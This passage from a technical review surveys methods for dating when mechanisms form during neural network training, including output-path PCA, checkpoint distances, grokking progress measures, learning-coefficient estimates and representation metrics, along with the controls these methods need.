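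Two things that both improve during training will usually correlate, whether or not they're connected. The labels also depend on the agent's own behaviour. An untrained agent wanders, so its future moves are hard to predict from anything. As its play becomes more purposeful, the probe scores could rise even if the layers represented no more about the future than before. McGrath and colleagues avoided this by using the same human games at every checkpoint. For Sokoban, retraining the probes on the visible board each time would show how much of the rise comes from more predictable behaviour.

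Bush and colleagues also measured how much the probe's score improved at each checkpoint between the first and last of the 15 extra ticks. Checkpoints with a larger improvement also solved more additional levels when given thinking time. More predictable behaviour is a less likely explanation here, because the first and last scores come from the same agent on the same levels.

The evidence for a planning mechanism comes mainly from the interventions. The probe curve alone could not show whether the agent used the directions or merely had habits that made its moves predictable. But the reported interventions were performed only on the finished agent, so the estimate of when the mechanism appeared still depends on the probe scores and the gains from thinking time. Repeating the corridor experiment at each checkpoint would show when the agent began to act on the plans that the probes detect.

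## What do the paths of a network's outputs show?

A probe may be able to read a property that the network doesn't use. Researchers can avoid this problem by tracking the network's outputs instead. They run every checkpoint on the same inputs, treat each checkpoint's combined outputs as one point in a high-dimensional space, and follow how that point moves during training. This requires no labels, but it describes only behaviour, so any conclusion about mechanisms needs further evidence.

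### From outputs to a path

Trajectory PCA draws this path in two dimensions. The researcher puts the outputs in a matrix $F$, with one row per checkpoint and one column per output, and subtracts each column's mean. A singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into three:

$$F=U\Lambda V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are directions in the space of outputs, ordered by how much the checkpoints vary along them. Multiplying $F$ by the first two columns gives each checkpoint two coordinates, PC1 and PC2. Joining these points in training order gives the path.

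Suppose a network has only three outputs and we have three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | −0.33 |

PC1 follows the steady growth of outputs 1 and 2 and accounts for 86% of the variance. PC2 follows output 3, which rises and then falls back, so the path bends at checkpoint 2. If output 3 depended on a temporary mechanism, the bend would mark when that mechanism was strongest.

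PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can easily miss a change that affects few outputs. If general improvement moves 8,000 outputs and a new skill moves 80 others by the same amount, the skill accounts for about 1% of the variance and may not appear in the first two components.

### Paths of per-token losses

Olsson and colleagues used a version of this method in their study of induction heads. They took one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded its loss at dozens of checkpoints of several models. They ran a single PCA on the losses from all the models, so that the paths shared the same axes. In models with more than one layer, the path turned abruptly while the induction heads were forming.

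The turn in the path supported a conclusion that already had better evidence, since attention scores and the bump in the loss pointed to the same time in training. Olsson and colleagues treated the plot as a high-level summary and noted that the models also move in directions it doesn't show.

Using losses instead of full outputs also misses changes that only move probability from one wrong token to another, because these don't affect the loss.

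### Two solutions to a regression task

A bend is easier to interpret if we know which behaviours the path might be moving between. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem with two known solutions. As in the regression experiment of Hoogland and colleagues, a transformer has to infer a hidden vector $t$ from pairs $(x_k,y_k)$, where $y_k$ is $t\cdot x_k$ plus noise. Each sequence contains 16 pairs, and each $x_k$ is a list of eight random numbers. The researchers called $t$ the task and, during training, drew it from a fixed list of $M$ tasks. They called $M$ the task diversity.

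One solution is to memorise the list. The model estimates $t$ as a weighted average of the listed tasks $t_1,\dots,t_M$, where tasks that fit the earlier pairs better get more weight:

$$\text{weight}_m\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which was 0.125. The other solution is ridge regression, which ignores the list and fits $t$ to the earlier pairs, with a penalty on large values:

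$$\hat t=(X^\top X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

In a one-dimensional version, suppose the list contains the tasks 0.5 and −1, and the only pair so far is $x=1$, $y=1$. Memorisation gives almost all the weight to 0.5, so its estimate is about 0.5. Ridge regression estimates $1/1.125\approx0.89$. Memorisation is more accurate on listed tasks, but ridge regression also works on new ones.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps. They used 24 task diversities, from 1 to 32,768 along with infinity, where every sequence has a new task. All the models started from the same weights.

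For the PCA, they used 512 sequences from a task that was on every finite list, which gave $512\times16=8{,}192$ predictions per checkpoint. They saved 2,203 checkpoints of each model and stacked the predictions from all of them in one matrix. They left the predictions of the two ideal solutions out of the PCA and placed them in the same plane afterwards.

### The detour through ridge regression

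The first two principal components explained 27.5% of the variance. PC1 followed each model's loss on the shared task, so it mostly measured progress. PC2 was related to the difference between ridge regression and memorisation, although the PCA's input included neither solution.

The outputs of models trained on few tasks moved directly towards memorisation. With an intermediate number of tasks, they moved first towards ridge regression and then towards memorisation, a pattern Carroll and colleagues call transient ridge. With 362 or more tasks, they moved to ridge regression and stayed there.

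The loss on new tasks showed the same pattern. At intermediate diversities, it fell as the model approached ridge regression, then rose as the model specialised. The table gives the step where this loss was lowest.

| Number of tasks | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Close to memorisation |
| 46 | 3,300 | Close to memorisation |
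| 64 | 9,200 | Close to memorisation |
| 128 | 14,700 | Close to memorisation |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | Close to ridge regression |

The learning rate rose steadily until step 50,000, so all these turns happened while it was still changing. But every model had the same schedule, so the schedule alone can't explain why they turned at different steps.

The predictions that contributed most to PC2 were the third, fourth and fifth in each sequence. At that point the network has seen too few pairs to determine a hidden vector with eight components, so knowing the list helps a lot. Later in the sequence, the two solutions give almost the same answers. If Carroll and colleagues had recorded only the last prediction, they would probably have seen much less of the detour.

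They didn't examine how the transformers compute these predictions, and they acknowledge that the models may not match either ideal solution on every input. The detour is therefore good evidence that one way of answering replaced another, but it doesn't show which components were responsible or when they first formed.

### The learning coefficient of the same models

Carroll and colleagues also used estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) to explain the detour. In the earlier Bayesian example, more data favoured the more complex solution. If ridge regression is simpler than memorising a medium-sized list, a model might adopt it first and abandon it later. Memorising a very short list should be simpler than ridge regression, which would explain why models trained on such lists made no detour.

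The estimates for the finished models mostly fit this account. The LLC of the memorising models increased with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge models near the task diversities where the detour began. The accuracy advantage of memorisation also shrank as the number of tasks grew, which the explanation requires.

However, the LLC of the memorising models stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, although a longer list should take more complexity to store. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these models may have memorised their tasks incompletely. The estimates for memorisation also call for caution because they come from finished models with few tasks, and the sampling chains for those models hadn't settled. The sampling used eight chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 steps of each discarded.

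The researchers also estimated the LLC throughout training. For some of the smaller intermediate diversities, it spiked near the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as we would expect if a more complex solution was replacing ridge regression. For larger intermediate diversities, the spike was weaker or absent. Those models turned near or during a decline in the LLC that affected all the models, which may have hidden the effect of the change in solution. The LLC possibly declined because some internal weights were collapsing towards zero.

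The output paths showed the detour more consistently than the LLC curves did. But the PCA used a family of related models, whose differences helped define PC2. With only one training run, the main directions of variation might not have separated the two solutions so well.

The Bayesian account also predicts that every model with a finite list will eventually memorise it, but not every model did. Those that didn't may have lacked the capacity, trained for too short a time or become less able to change. Near the threshold where models stopped memorising, loss on new tasks reached its lowest point between about steps 25,000 and 40,000. Training continued for more than 100,000 steps after that, which is some evidence against short training as the explanation. Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about the cause.

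### Why random walks also bend

A path can bend smoothly even if nothing in particular happened at the bend. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analysed a random walk, in which every step is independent of the last and has no preferred direction. They proved that with many steps and far more dimensions than steps, component $k$ explains a share of the variance equal to

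$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

This is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A large share in the first component is therefore not evidence of an organised process. The shape of the path is equally predictable. After $t$ of $n$ steps, the coordinate on component $k$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi kt}{n}\right)$$

| Fraction of the walk completed | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|
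| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 3/4 | −0.71 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The path is a parabola that turns exactly halfway through. Plotting other pairs of components gives more elaborate loops. These shapes are called Lissajous curves, the figures a point traces when one oscillation moves it horizontally and another moves it vertically.

The curves are smooth because independent steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The squared distance between two points on a random walk is therefore almost exactly proportional to the number of steps between them. Every such walk has nearly the same geometry, so PCA gives nearly the same picture. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the formula.

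Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tracked the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, while it trained on ImageNet. In the middle of training, the path strongly resembled a random walk, except that the first component explained more of the variance. This resemblance makes the bends in the plot poor evidence of when anything happened, even though the classifier was learning during the run.

### Checking that a bend is real

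Carroll and colleagues warn about Lissajous curves, and say they treat the turning points in their paths as meaningful only because these agree with the loss on new tasks. That loss comes from different sequences and doesn't depend on the PCA. I think this is convincing, especially because models with the same checkpoint schedule took different routes. Carroll and colleagues also used all 8,192 predictions to measure each model's distance from the two ideal solutions, so the result doesn't depend only on how close the points look in a two-dimensional plot.

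But this check required knowing which unusual inputs would make the loss rise or fall at the right time, and someone searching for an unknown mechanism wouldn't know that. Comparing the path with simulated random walks doesn't require that knowledge. The researcher can generate many walks with the same number of checkpoints and similar step sizes, run the same PCA on each, and see how often they produce an equally sharp bend.

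A random-walk simulation has to match the analysis it is compared with. In a joint PCA of 24 independent random walks from the same starting point, the first two components would explain only about 7% of the variance, because each walk would need its own directions. The 27.5% in the regression study is well above that, which suggests that the models shared directions of development. This isn't surprising, since they started from the same weights and learned related tasks.

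The spacing of checkpoints also matters, because PCA gives every checkpoint the same weight. In the regression study, only 10% of checkpoints would come from the first 15,000 steps if they were spaced every 100 steps, compared with nearly three quarters if they were spaced logarithmically. Carroll and colleagues found that the two spacings gave fairly different curves, and that combining them gave curves similar to those from logarithmic spacing alone. The number of input sequences mattered much less, and 16 were enough for roughly stable results.

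An ordinary random walk may also be the wrong comparison for outputs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase et al., 2025) measured how far the Pythia language models moved between steps 120,000 and 130,000. The squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to time, as in a random walk. For the log-probabilities that the models gave to 10,000 texts, the squared distance grew roughly as time to the power 0.2, so ten times as much training produced only about 1.6 times the squared distance.

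Many different weights compute nearly the same function, so weights can keep drifting while the outputs hardly change. A control for outputs late in training should therefore use a random walk that tends to turn back on itself. Early in training, when the outputs move rapidly in a consistent direction, the control should also include a steady drift. An ordinary random walk has neither property, so a real output path could look unusual beside it for that reason alone.

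### Distances between nearby checkpoints

Instead of drawing the whole path, researchers can measure how fast the outputs are changing at each point. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, compare the checkpoints just before a given step with those just after it. Let $p(x)$ be the average probability that the earlier checkpoints give to text $x$ after a fixed prompt, and $q(x)$ the average for the later ones. One of their measures, the linear dissimilarity, works out as

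$$D=\frac12\sum_x\frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. A peak in $D$ marks a step where the outputs changed unusually fast. For example, a model might give these probabilities to the next token:

| Next token | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
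| Wrong token A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Wrong token B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

Half the sum is 0.18, so the measure registers a change even though the loss is 0.69 nats at both checkpoints. For longer continuations, there are too many possible texts to sum over, so Arnold and colleagues estimate the distance from samples.

They first tested the method on changes in the prompt by asking Mistral-7B-Instruct whether various whole numbers were larger than 42. The distance peaked at 42, where the right answer changes. Peaks still need to be explained, because they may have other causes. When the prompt was just a number, the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer writes numbers up to 2020 as one token but splits 2021 into two.

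The researchers compared Pythia checkpoints saved every 1,000 training steps. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,536 ten-token continuations of every prompt. With seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?", the average distance between neighbouring checkpoints peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. These peaks came from single unusual checkpoints, where the outputs changed severely and then returned almost to normal at the next checkpoint, so they were not signs of a lasting change.

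Arnold and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints on either side of each unusual one. Averaging six checkpoints on each side also reduced the effect of outliers, though averaging over more checkpoints makes it harder to date a quick change. A peak near step 80,000 remained after the averaging. The weights in one layer changed rapidly at about the same time, but the researchers didn't establish a connection.

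The distance was also large at the start of training, when the model was learning fastest. If Pythia formed its induction heads after about as many tokens as the models of Olsson and colleagues, the heads formed between roughly steps 1,200 and 2,400. Their formation would then be part of the early peak, along with everything else the model was learning. Prompts with repeated text might separate it from those other changes, since some of the other peaks depended on the prompt.

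### What counts as a large distance?

To recognise an unusual distance, we need to know the usual ones, which Kishino and colleagues estimate for Pythia using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how different two distributions are. They take the log-probabilities of whole texts and subtract each model's average and each text's average. Half the average squared difference between two of the resulting vectors approximates the KL divergence, which also gives paths of log-probabilities a clearer meaning.

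After the initial warm-up, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart typically differed by 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte early in training and by 0.01 to 0.05 later. A distance of 0.1 between neighbouring checkpoints late in training would therefore be unusual. For comparison, two finished 410-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seed were about 0.1 bits per byte apart.

Even then, the cause might be a fault. Kishino and colleagues excluded two of the nine 410-million-parameter runs because the KL divergence had revealed spikes in their training loss. They also excluded a checkpoint of a larger model because its weights were anomalous.

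Small distances don't rule out new mechanisms either. From step 10,000 onwards, the distance between neighbouring checkpoints stayed within a narrow range, yet most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia appeared during this period. A network can therefore gain identifiable features without an obvious jump in its average behaviour.

### A claimed transition in a small transformer

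In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report a transition that the loss curve doesn't show. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

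Between about steps 230 and 250, the average length of correct words began to jump from 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. For example, the model wrote "y" and "yo" less often and "you" more often. These changes appeared across the five seeds, so the model probably started to write longer words around then.

The statistical evidence for a sudden reorganisation is much weaker. Hong and Hong split the text into 21-word windows and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. They compared these counts with a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. For correct words, the ratio of variance to mean started near 1 and ended below 1, while for incorrect words it did the opposite. They interpret this reversal as a sign that the model had begun to use words in a regular, structured way.

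But a window of fixed size can produce the same reversal without any such structure. If each word is correct with probability $r$, independently of the others, the counts follow a binomial distribution. The ratio is then $1-r$ for correct words and $r$ for incorrect ones:

| Share of correct words | Ratio for correct words | Ratio for incorrect words |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
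| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The ratios would cross even if the model improved slowly and steadily. But they briefly moved back towards their earlier values during the reported transition, which steady improvement can't explain. A temporary fall in the share of correct words could explain the reversal and would fit the peak in incorrect vocabulary.

The study also uses KL divergence, but to compare the word counts at each checkpoint with a Poisson distribution rather than with the counts at another checkpoint. For correct words, this divergence rises as their share rises, because a binomial distribution then looks less like a Poisson. The divergence therefore doesn't independently confirm the change in the ratios, as Hong and Hong suggest it does.

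By default, Hong and Hong had the model always choose the most probable next character, which could have made a gradual change look sudden. If the probability of "o" after "y" rises from 49% to 51% and overtakes the only serious alternative, the model switches from never writing "yo" in that context to always writing it. Word counts from such text can jump even though the probabilities barely changed.

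Hong and Hong acknowledge that they didn't connect their measures to anything inside the network. A useful next step would be to give all the saved checkpoints the same prompts and compare their next-character probabilities directly. If the probabilities also changed unusually fast around step 240 in every seed, there would be more reason to look for a new mechanism there.

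## Which methods notice a known mechanism, and how early?

A bend or peak in a curve is easier to trust if the same method has already detected a mechanism researchers understand. Modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, is a good test because researchers know the whole algorithm a small network learns and can measure how much of it is present at each earlier checkpoint. These networks also grok, meaning they generalize long after they fit the training data, so a sensitive method could detect the mechanism during the long plateau in between.

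### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

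The finished network does the sum with angles. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w_k=2\pi k/113$. The embedding turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $w_ka$ and $w_kb$. The attention heads and the neurons after them then combine these with identities such as

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ at several frequencies $w_k$ and add the results. Each cosine equals 1 when $c$ is correct.

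A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With $k=14$ alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 2.6.

A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of the frequencies improved it slightly.

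### Two losses that track the circuit

Nanda and colleagues used this description to define two measurements for earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the key frequencies, so it falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task alone. The excluded loss is the loss after removing only the key frequencies, and on training pairs it measures how well the network would do from memory.

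Suppose on an unseen pair, the circuit puts the right answer 4 logits ahead of its only serious rival, while the memorising components put the rival ahead by 6. Overall, the rival is 2 logits ahead, so the loss is 2.13 nats, but the restricted loss is only 0.02. If the memorising components later shrink until they put the rival just 1 logit ahead, the network will answer correctly, although the circuit hasn't changed.

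*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a set of seminar slides on the study, lists how the two losses move in each of three phases:

- **Memorisation.** The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, because the network doesn't use the key frequencies yet.
- **Circuit formation.** The excluded loss rises as the network relies more on the circuit, and the restricted loss starts to fall.
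- **Cleanup.** The excluded loss levels off, the restricted loss keeps falling, and the test loss suddenly drops.

Test accuracy therefore jumps during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorising components, rather than when the circuit first forms. But researchers can calculate these losses only after they have found the key frequencies in the finished network. The measures are also specific to the task, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) makes this point about the Fourier analysis behind them. Their best use is as a reference for judging more general methods.

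### The learning coefficient during grokking

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) estimated the LLC of networks that learned addition modulo 53. The networks had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, each of which squares its input. On average over 100 random seeds, the LLC peaked before the network generalised, then fell while validation accuracy rose sharply. The estimate used only training data, so it could detect the change without held-out examples.

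Unlike in the earlier Bayesian example, both solutions here fit the training data almost perfectly, so the simpler one should replace the more complex one and the LLC should fall. But the LLC rose when the mouse's policy improved, so anyone using it to look for an unknown mechanism has to treat both rises and falls as signals, which makes false alarms more likely.

Cullen and colleagues also tracked curvature using the trace of the Hessian. The trace peaked and fell together with the LLC, so it would have detected the transition equally well. The two diverged only after accuracy had stopped changing, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise. The researchers interpret this as the network simplifying what it had already learned, so both changes would be false alarms for someone looking for new mechanisms.

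Their formulas for the LLC don't explain the fall. For $p$ possible answers and $K$ hidden units, the LLC of the memorising solution lies between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$, and that of the generalising solution is $K(3p-1)/2$. With the experiment's values, the LLC is between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorising and about 80,900 for generalising, so the formulas imply a rise instead.

These values aren't strictly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the hidden layer as fixed, while the sampled estimate varies all the weights. The generalising value would also be lower if many hidden units duplicated one another. So the evidence that the LLC detects this transition comes from the measured curves rather than the formulas.

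### Representations and readouts

A network may have useful representations before its last layer uses them well. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful the representations were separately from how well the last layer used them. The researchers grouped the representations just before the last layer by correct answer and projected them onto random subspaces to find the critical dimension, which is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear classifier can separate the groups at least half the time. A lower value means the groups are easier to separate.

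The arrangement of a network's activations can change without affecting a probe's accuracy. Suppose two groups lie on either side of a boundary, each centred two standard deviations away from it. The best linear classifier gets 97.7% right, however widely the groups spread parallel to the boundary. A classifier that uses a direction 45 degrees from the best one also gets 97.7% right if the groups spread a tenth as widely parallel to the boundary as across it, but only 58% if they spread ten times as widely.

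Chou and colleagues tested networks on addition modulo 113, on composing permutations of five objects, and on finding the parity of three hidden bits among 40. They trained an ordinary feedforward network and a transformer on each task, with three seeds. They dated the start of grokking to the checkpoint where test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum or, for the parity task, where it passed 60%. About 5% to 50% of the total fall in critical dimension on test data came before that point, compared with about 20% to 80% on training data.

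Representations therefore improved during the plateau, as the restricted loss also suggests. The test figures are better evidence of this than the training figures, because a network that only memorises must also separate its training examples by answer. Some of the early fall happened before the network had fitted the training data. In the cases near 5%, someone watching the curve could easily have missed the fall.

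The researchers also used a CKA score to compare the representations with the correct answers instead of with another checkpoint. The score was higher for training pairs than for test pairs during the plateau, and the gap closed as grokking finished. The gap was much smaller in control networks that generalised without a long delay, but these were trained with different settings. For example, the control for the feedforward network on modular addition had a learning rate 20 times higher and a larger training set. The controls also learned the task, so they can't show how the score would behave in a network that never finds the rule.

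Chou and colleagues reproduced an earlier experiment in which five groups of small networks changed their features by different amounts. Critical dimension ranked the groups correctly throughout training, but CKA with the labels did not. This is a reason to prefer critical dimension, although we can't infer from it how well CKA between two checkpoints would work.

### A delayed rise without a new mechanism

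Test accuracy can also rise late for other reasons. Chou and colleagues re-examined a reported case of grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network started with weights six times their usual size and trained on 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Its test accuracy rose late and ended at about 80%.

During the plateau, the accuracy of a linear probe fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representations were getting worse. The network's last layer had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the probe did. Chou and colleagues conclude that the delay came from a badly adjusted last layer on top of deteriorating representations. The delay and these warning signs disappeared when the network had ordinary starting weights and more training images. Researchers who used the late rise in accuracy to date a new mechanism would probably have tested their detectors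 against the wrong event.

### Signals with little or no lead

Other measures change when test accuracy does. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) looks for loops in the embeddings, which are a reasonable sign of this circuit because it places numbers on circles. In a feedforward network learning addition modulo 197, the score for the most persistent loop rose from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35 at grokking. In a transformer on the same task, similar scores rose at grokking and the local dimension, roughly the number of directions in which nearby representations spread out, fell. The loop score gives no early warning, but it does give some information about the shape of what the network learned.

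*Less is More* (2025) also found that the local dimension on training data fell in networks that grokked modular addition. There was no comparable fall in runs that did not grok, which is better evidence against false alarms than successful runs alone would be.

Even a measure built from the mechanism may give very little warning on another task. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to decide whether two numbers have the same parity. They adapted the restricted loss to this task and found that it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. In one run, the network fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy around epoch 9,625, so a 50-epoch warning would cover about half a percent of the time between those two points.

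Lin and Wang found a much earlier change by disturbing the network. They took a checkpoint from the plateau, briefly raised or lowered weight decay, then restored it and continued training. Early in the plateau, stronger and weaker disturbances had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. In the example run, starting at about epoch 5,000 to 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance, more weight decay made the network generalise sooner and less made it generalise later. The size of the weights can't explain the change, because it stayed within about 4% of its starting value throughout the plateau.

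But researchers could not have used this signal at epoch 5,500, because it measures when each disturbed copy generalises, and they have to train the copies until that happens. The example run required 3,310 copies. The experiment still shows that the network's state had changed long before its accuracy did, and that the restricted loss gave little sign of that change.

### Comparing the methods

These lead times shouldn't be ranked together, because an epoch contained a different number of updates in each experiment. Nanda and colleagues' network used all its training data in every update, so it had made about 10,000 updates by epoch 10,000. Chou and colleagues' transformer used the same modulus but made about 19 updates per epoch and trained for only 500 epochs.

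Definitions of grokking differ too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) requires test accuracy to first pass 95% at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 100%, whereas Chou and colleagues generally place the start at 5% of the eventual maximum. If accuracy takes 1,000 epochs to climb from 5% to 95%, this choice changes the lead time of every earlier signal by 1,000 epochs.

Ranking the methods fairly would require running them all on the same checkpoints. No published study appears to do this with the LLC and the methods in the table. The closest comparisons pair the LLC with a single alternative, such as curvature in Cullen and colleagues' experiment or output paths in the study of transient ridge. It is also unclear how early CKA between checkpoints, crosscoders, POLCA or trajectory PCA would detect the addition circuit.

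The table therefore combines evidence from different networks and tasks. Entries marked "calculated" come from worked examples rather than trained networks.

| Method | Known mechanisms or solutions registered | Known misses | False alarms | Must a researcher name the property first? | Does the signal show what changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | The addition circuit, during the plateau | Almost no lead when deciding whether two numbers have the same parity | Not established | Yes, the whole mechanism | Yes |
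| Token loss curves | Separate parity subtasks; digit position in addition | Carrying in addition | Unrelated tokens of similar frequency | No | Partly, through the tokens that improve |
| POLCA | Carrying in addition | A skill that helps only once another exists (calculated) | Noise can produce late "breakthroughs" (calculated) | No | Partly, through the tokens in each cluster |
| CKA between checkpoints | No known circuit; some phases of image-classifier training | Weak new features (calculated) | An old feature that grows, or one unusual input (calculated) | No | No |
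| Critical dimension | Solutions to addition, permutation and parity tasks, partly before grokking | Not established | Memorisation can lower it on training data | Only the correct answers | No |
| Crosscoder | Features for induction and grammar | Weak features; new uses of old features | Old features that the sparsity penalty hid earlier | No | Yes, as a list of features |
| Probe | Plans in the Sokoban agent | Properties that nobody labelled | Readable information that the network doesn't use | Yes | Only for the chosen property |
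| Trajectory PCA | Transient ridge; a turn while induction heads formed | Changes that affect few outputs (calculated) | Bends that also occur in random walks | No | Only through the outputs that moved |
| LLC | The addition circuit; stages of a small language model; phases of the mouse's policy | Separate changes within one stage | Falls after learning has finished | No | No, unless researchers refine it |

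The last entry matters because a refined LLC can point to particular heads. Barez and colleagues report that heads with similar roles had similar refined LLC curves, and that the analysis revealed a previously undocumented circuit for common token sequences. However, the demonstration used only a toy model.

A method that works on modular addition may also not work on language models. A network that groks usually trains on the same few thousand examples repeatedly, while language models mostly see new text. Barez and colleagues caution that no study has shown that the quantitative results of grokking experiments hold for large-scale pretraining.

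### Controls for every method

A change in the learning rate can make any measure change faster or slower. Chou and colleagues trained several networks while gradually lowering the rate, which could flatten a curve late in training. They kept the rate constant for the transformer that learned to compose permutations, and its critical dimension also fell gradually, so the schedule can't be the only explanation. A more direct control is to return to a checkpoint from before the rate changed and continue training one copy at the old rate and another at the new one. If the signal appears in both, the change in the rate didn't cause it.

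A logarithmic time axis can make steady growth look sudden. If a quantity grows by the same amount every epoch, half of its growth appears in the last 7.5% of a logarithmic axis that runs from epoch 1 to epoch 10,000. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses a logarithmic axis to mark when several measures and validation accuracy start to rise in a training run on modular addition. Equal distances on this axis represent equal ratios, so a gap that spans 100 epochs near the start could span thousands near the end. Researchers should state how many steps before accuracy each measure starts to rise, and plot the curves on both linear and logarithmic axes.

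Checkpoints also have to be close enough together to measure a short lead. Chou and colleagues used about 200 checkpoints per run, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. In a run of 10,000 epochs, that puts neighbouring checkpoints about 240 epochs apart near epoch 5,000, so the 50-epoch lead that Lin and Wang found would usually fall between two of them. Chou and colleagues also smoothed over five checkpoints before dating the rise in accuracy, which makes short leads even harder to measure. One remedy is to find the approximate time first, then rerun that part of training with more frequent checkpoints.

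Repeating training with different seeds shows whether a signal is reliable, but as with token losses, researchers should record when events occur in each run before averaging. It also matters which runs they include. Only one of Chou and colleagues' three transformers clearly grokked on the parity task. Lin and Wang's main analysis covered 70 runs, but they selected runs with a clear plateau followed by a fairly sharp rise. This is sensible for studying the plateau, but it can't show how often the same signal appears in networks that never generalise.

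A useful negative control would be to assign a random answer to each pair of numbers. The network could still memorise its training pairs, but there would be no rule to learn. Any signal that appears with both the normal and the random answers is evidence of memorisation or ordinary drift, not of the addition circuit.

Researchers should choose the measure, the size of change that counts and the period to search before they look at the curves. If they watch 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of crossing its threshold by accident during the plateau, there is a 64% chance that at least one will cross. If they then report only the measure that crossed, the accident will look like an early warning.

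### Matching known events and predicting new ones

Even with good controls, matching a signal to an event that has already happened is easier than predicting one. Barez and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective, and that nobody has yet shown it can predict a transition. Nearly all the early-warning evidence they survey has the same limitation, so this is not a reason to prefer other methods over the LLC.

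Some methods depend even more directly on later checkpoints. The restricted loss needs the key frequencies from the finished network. POLCA uses directions from later checkpoints to analyse earlier ones, and the axes in trajectory PCA depend on the whole run. A crosscoder can't list what is new at a checkpoint until that checkpoint exists. To use these methods during training, researchers would have to refit them at each new checkpoint without later data. A signal that is clear in the complete run might then be much weaker.

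The LLC, by contrast, needs only the current checkpoint, as does a probe for a property chosen in advance. But researchers can recognise a peak in the LLC only after the value has started to fall. Singular learning theory doesn't predict when the transition will happen either. Cullen and colleagues use it to explain which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer, but they don't establish how long training takes to move from one to the other.

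Some predictions have succeeded in neighbouring areas. According to Barez and colleagues, a theory that explains grokking as a competition between circuits correctly predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise. Researchers have also fine-tuned small models to forecast whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. The theory's predictions concern training conditions and the forecasts rely on behaviour, so neither tests whether a signal inside a network can predict when its next mechanism will appear.

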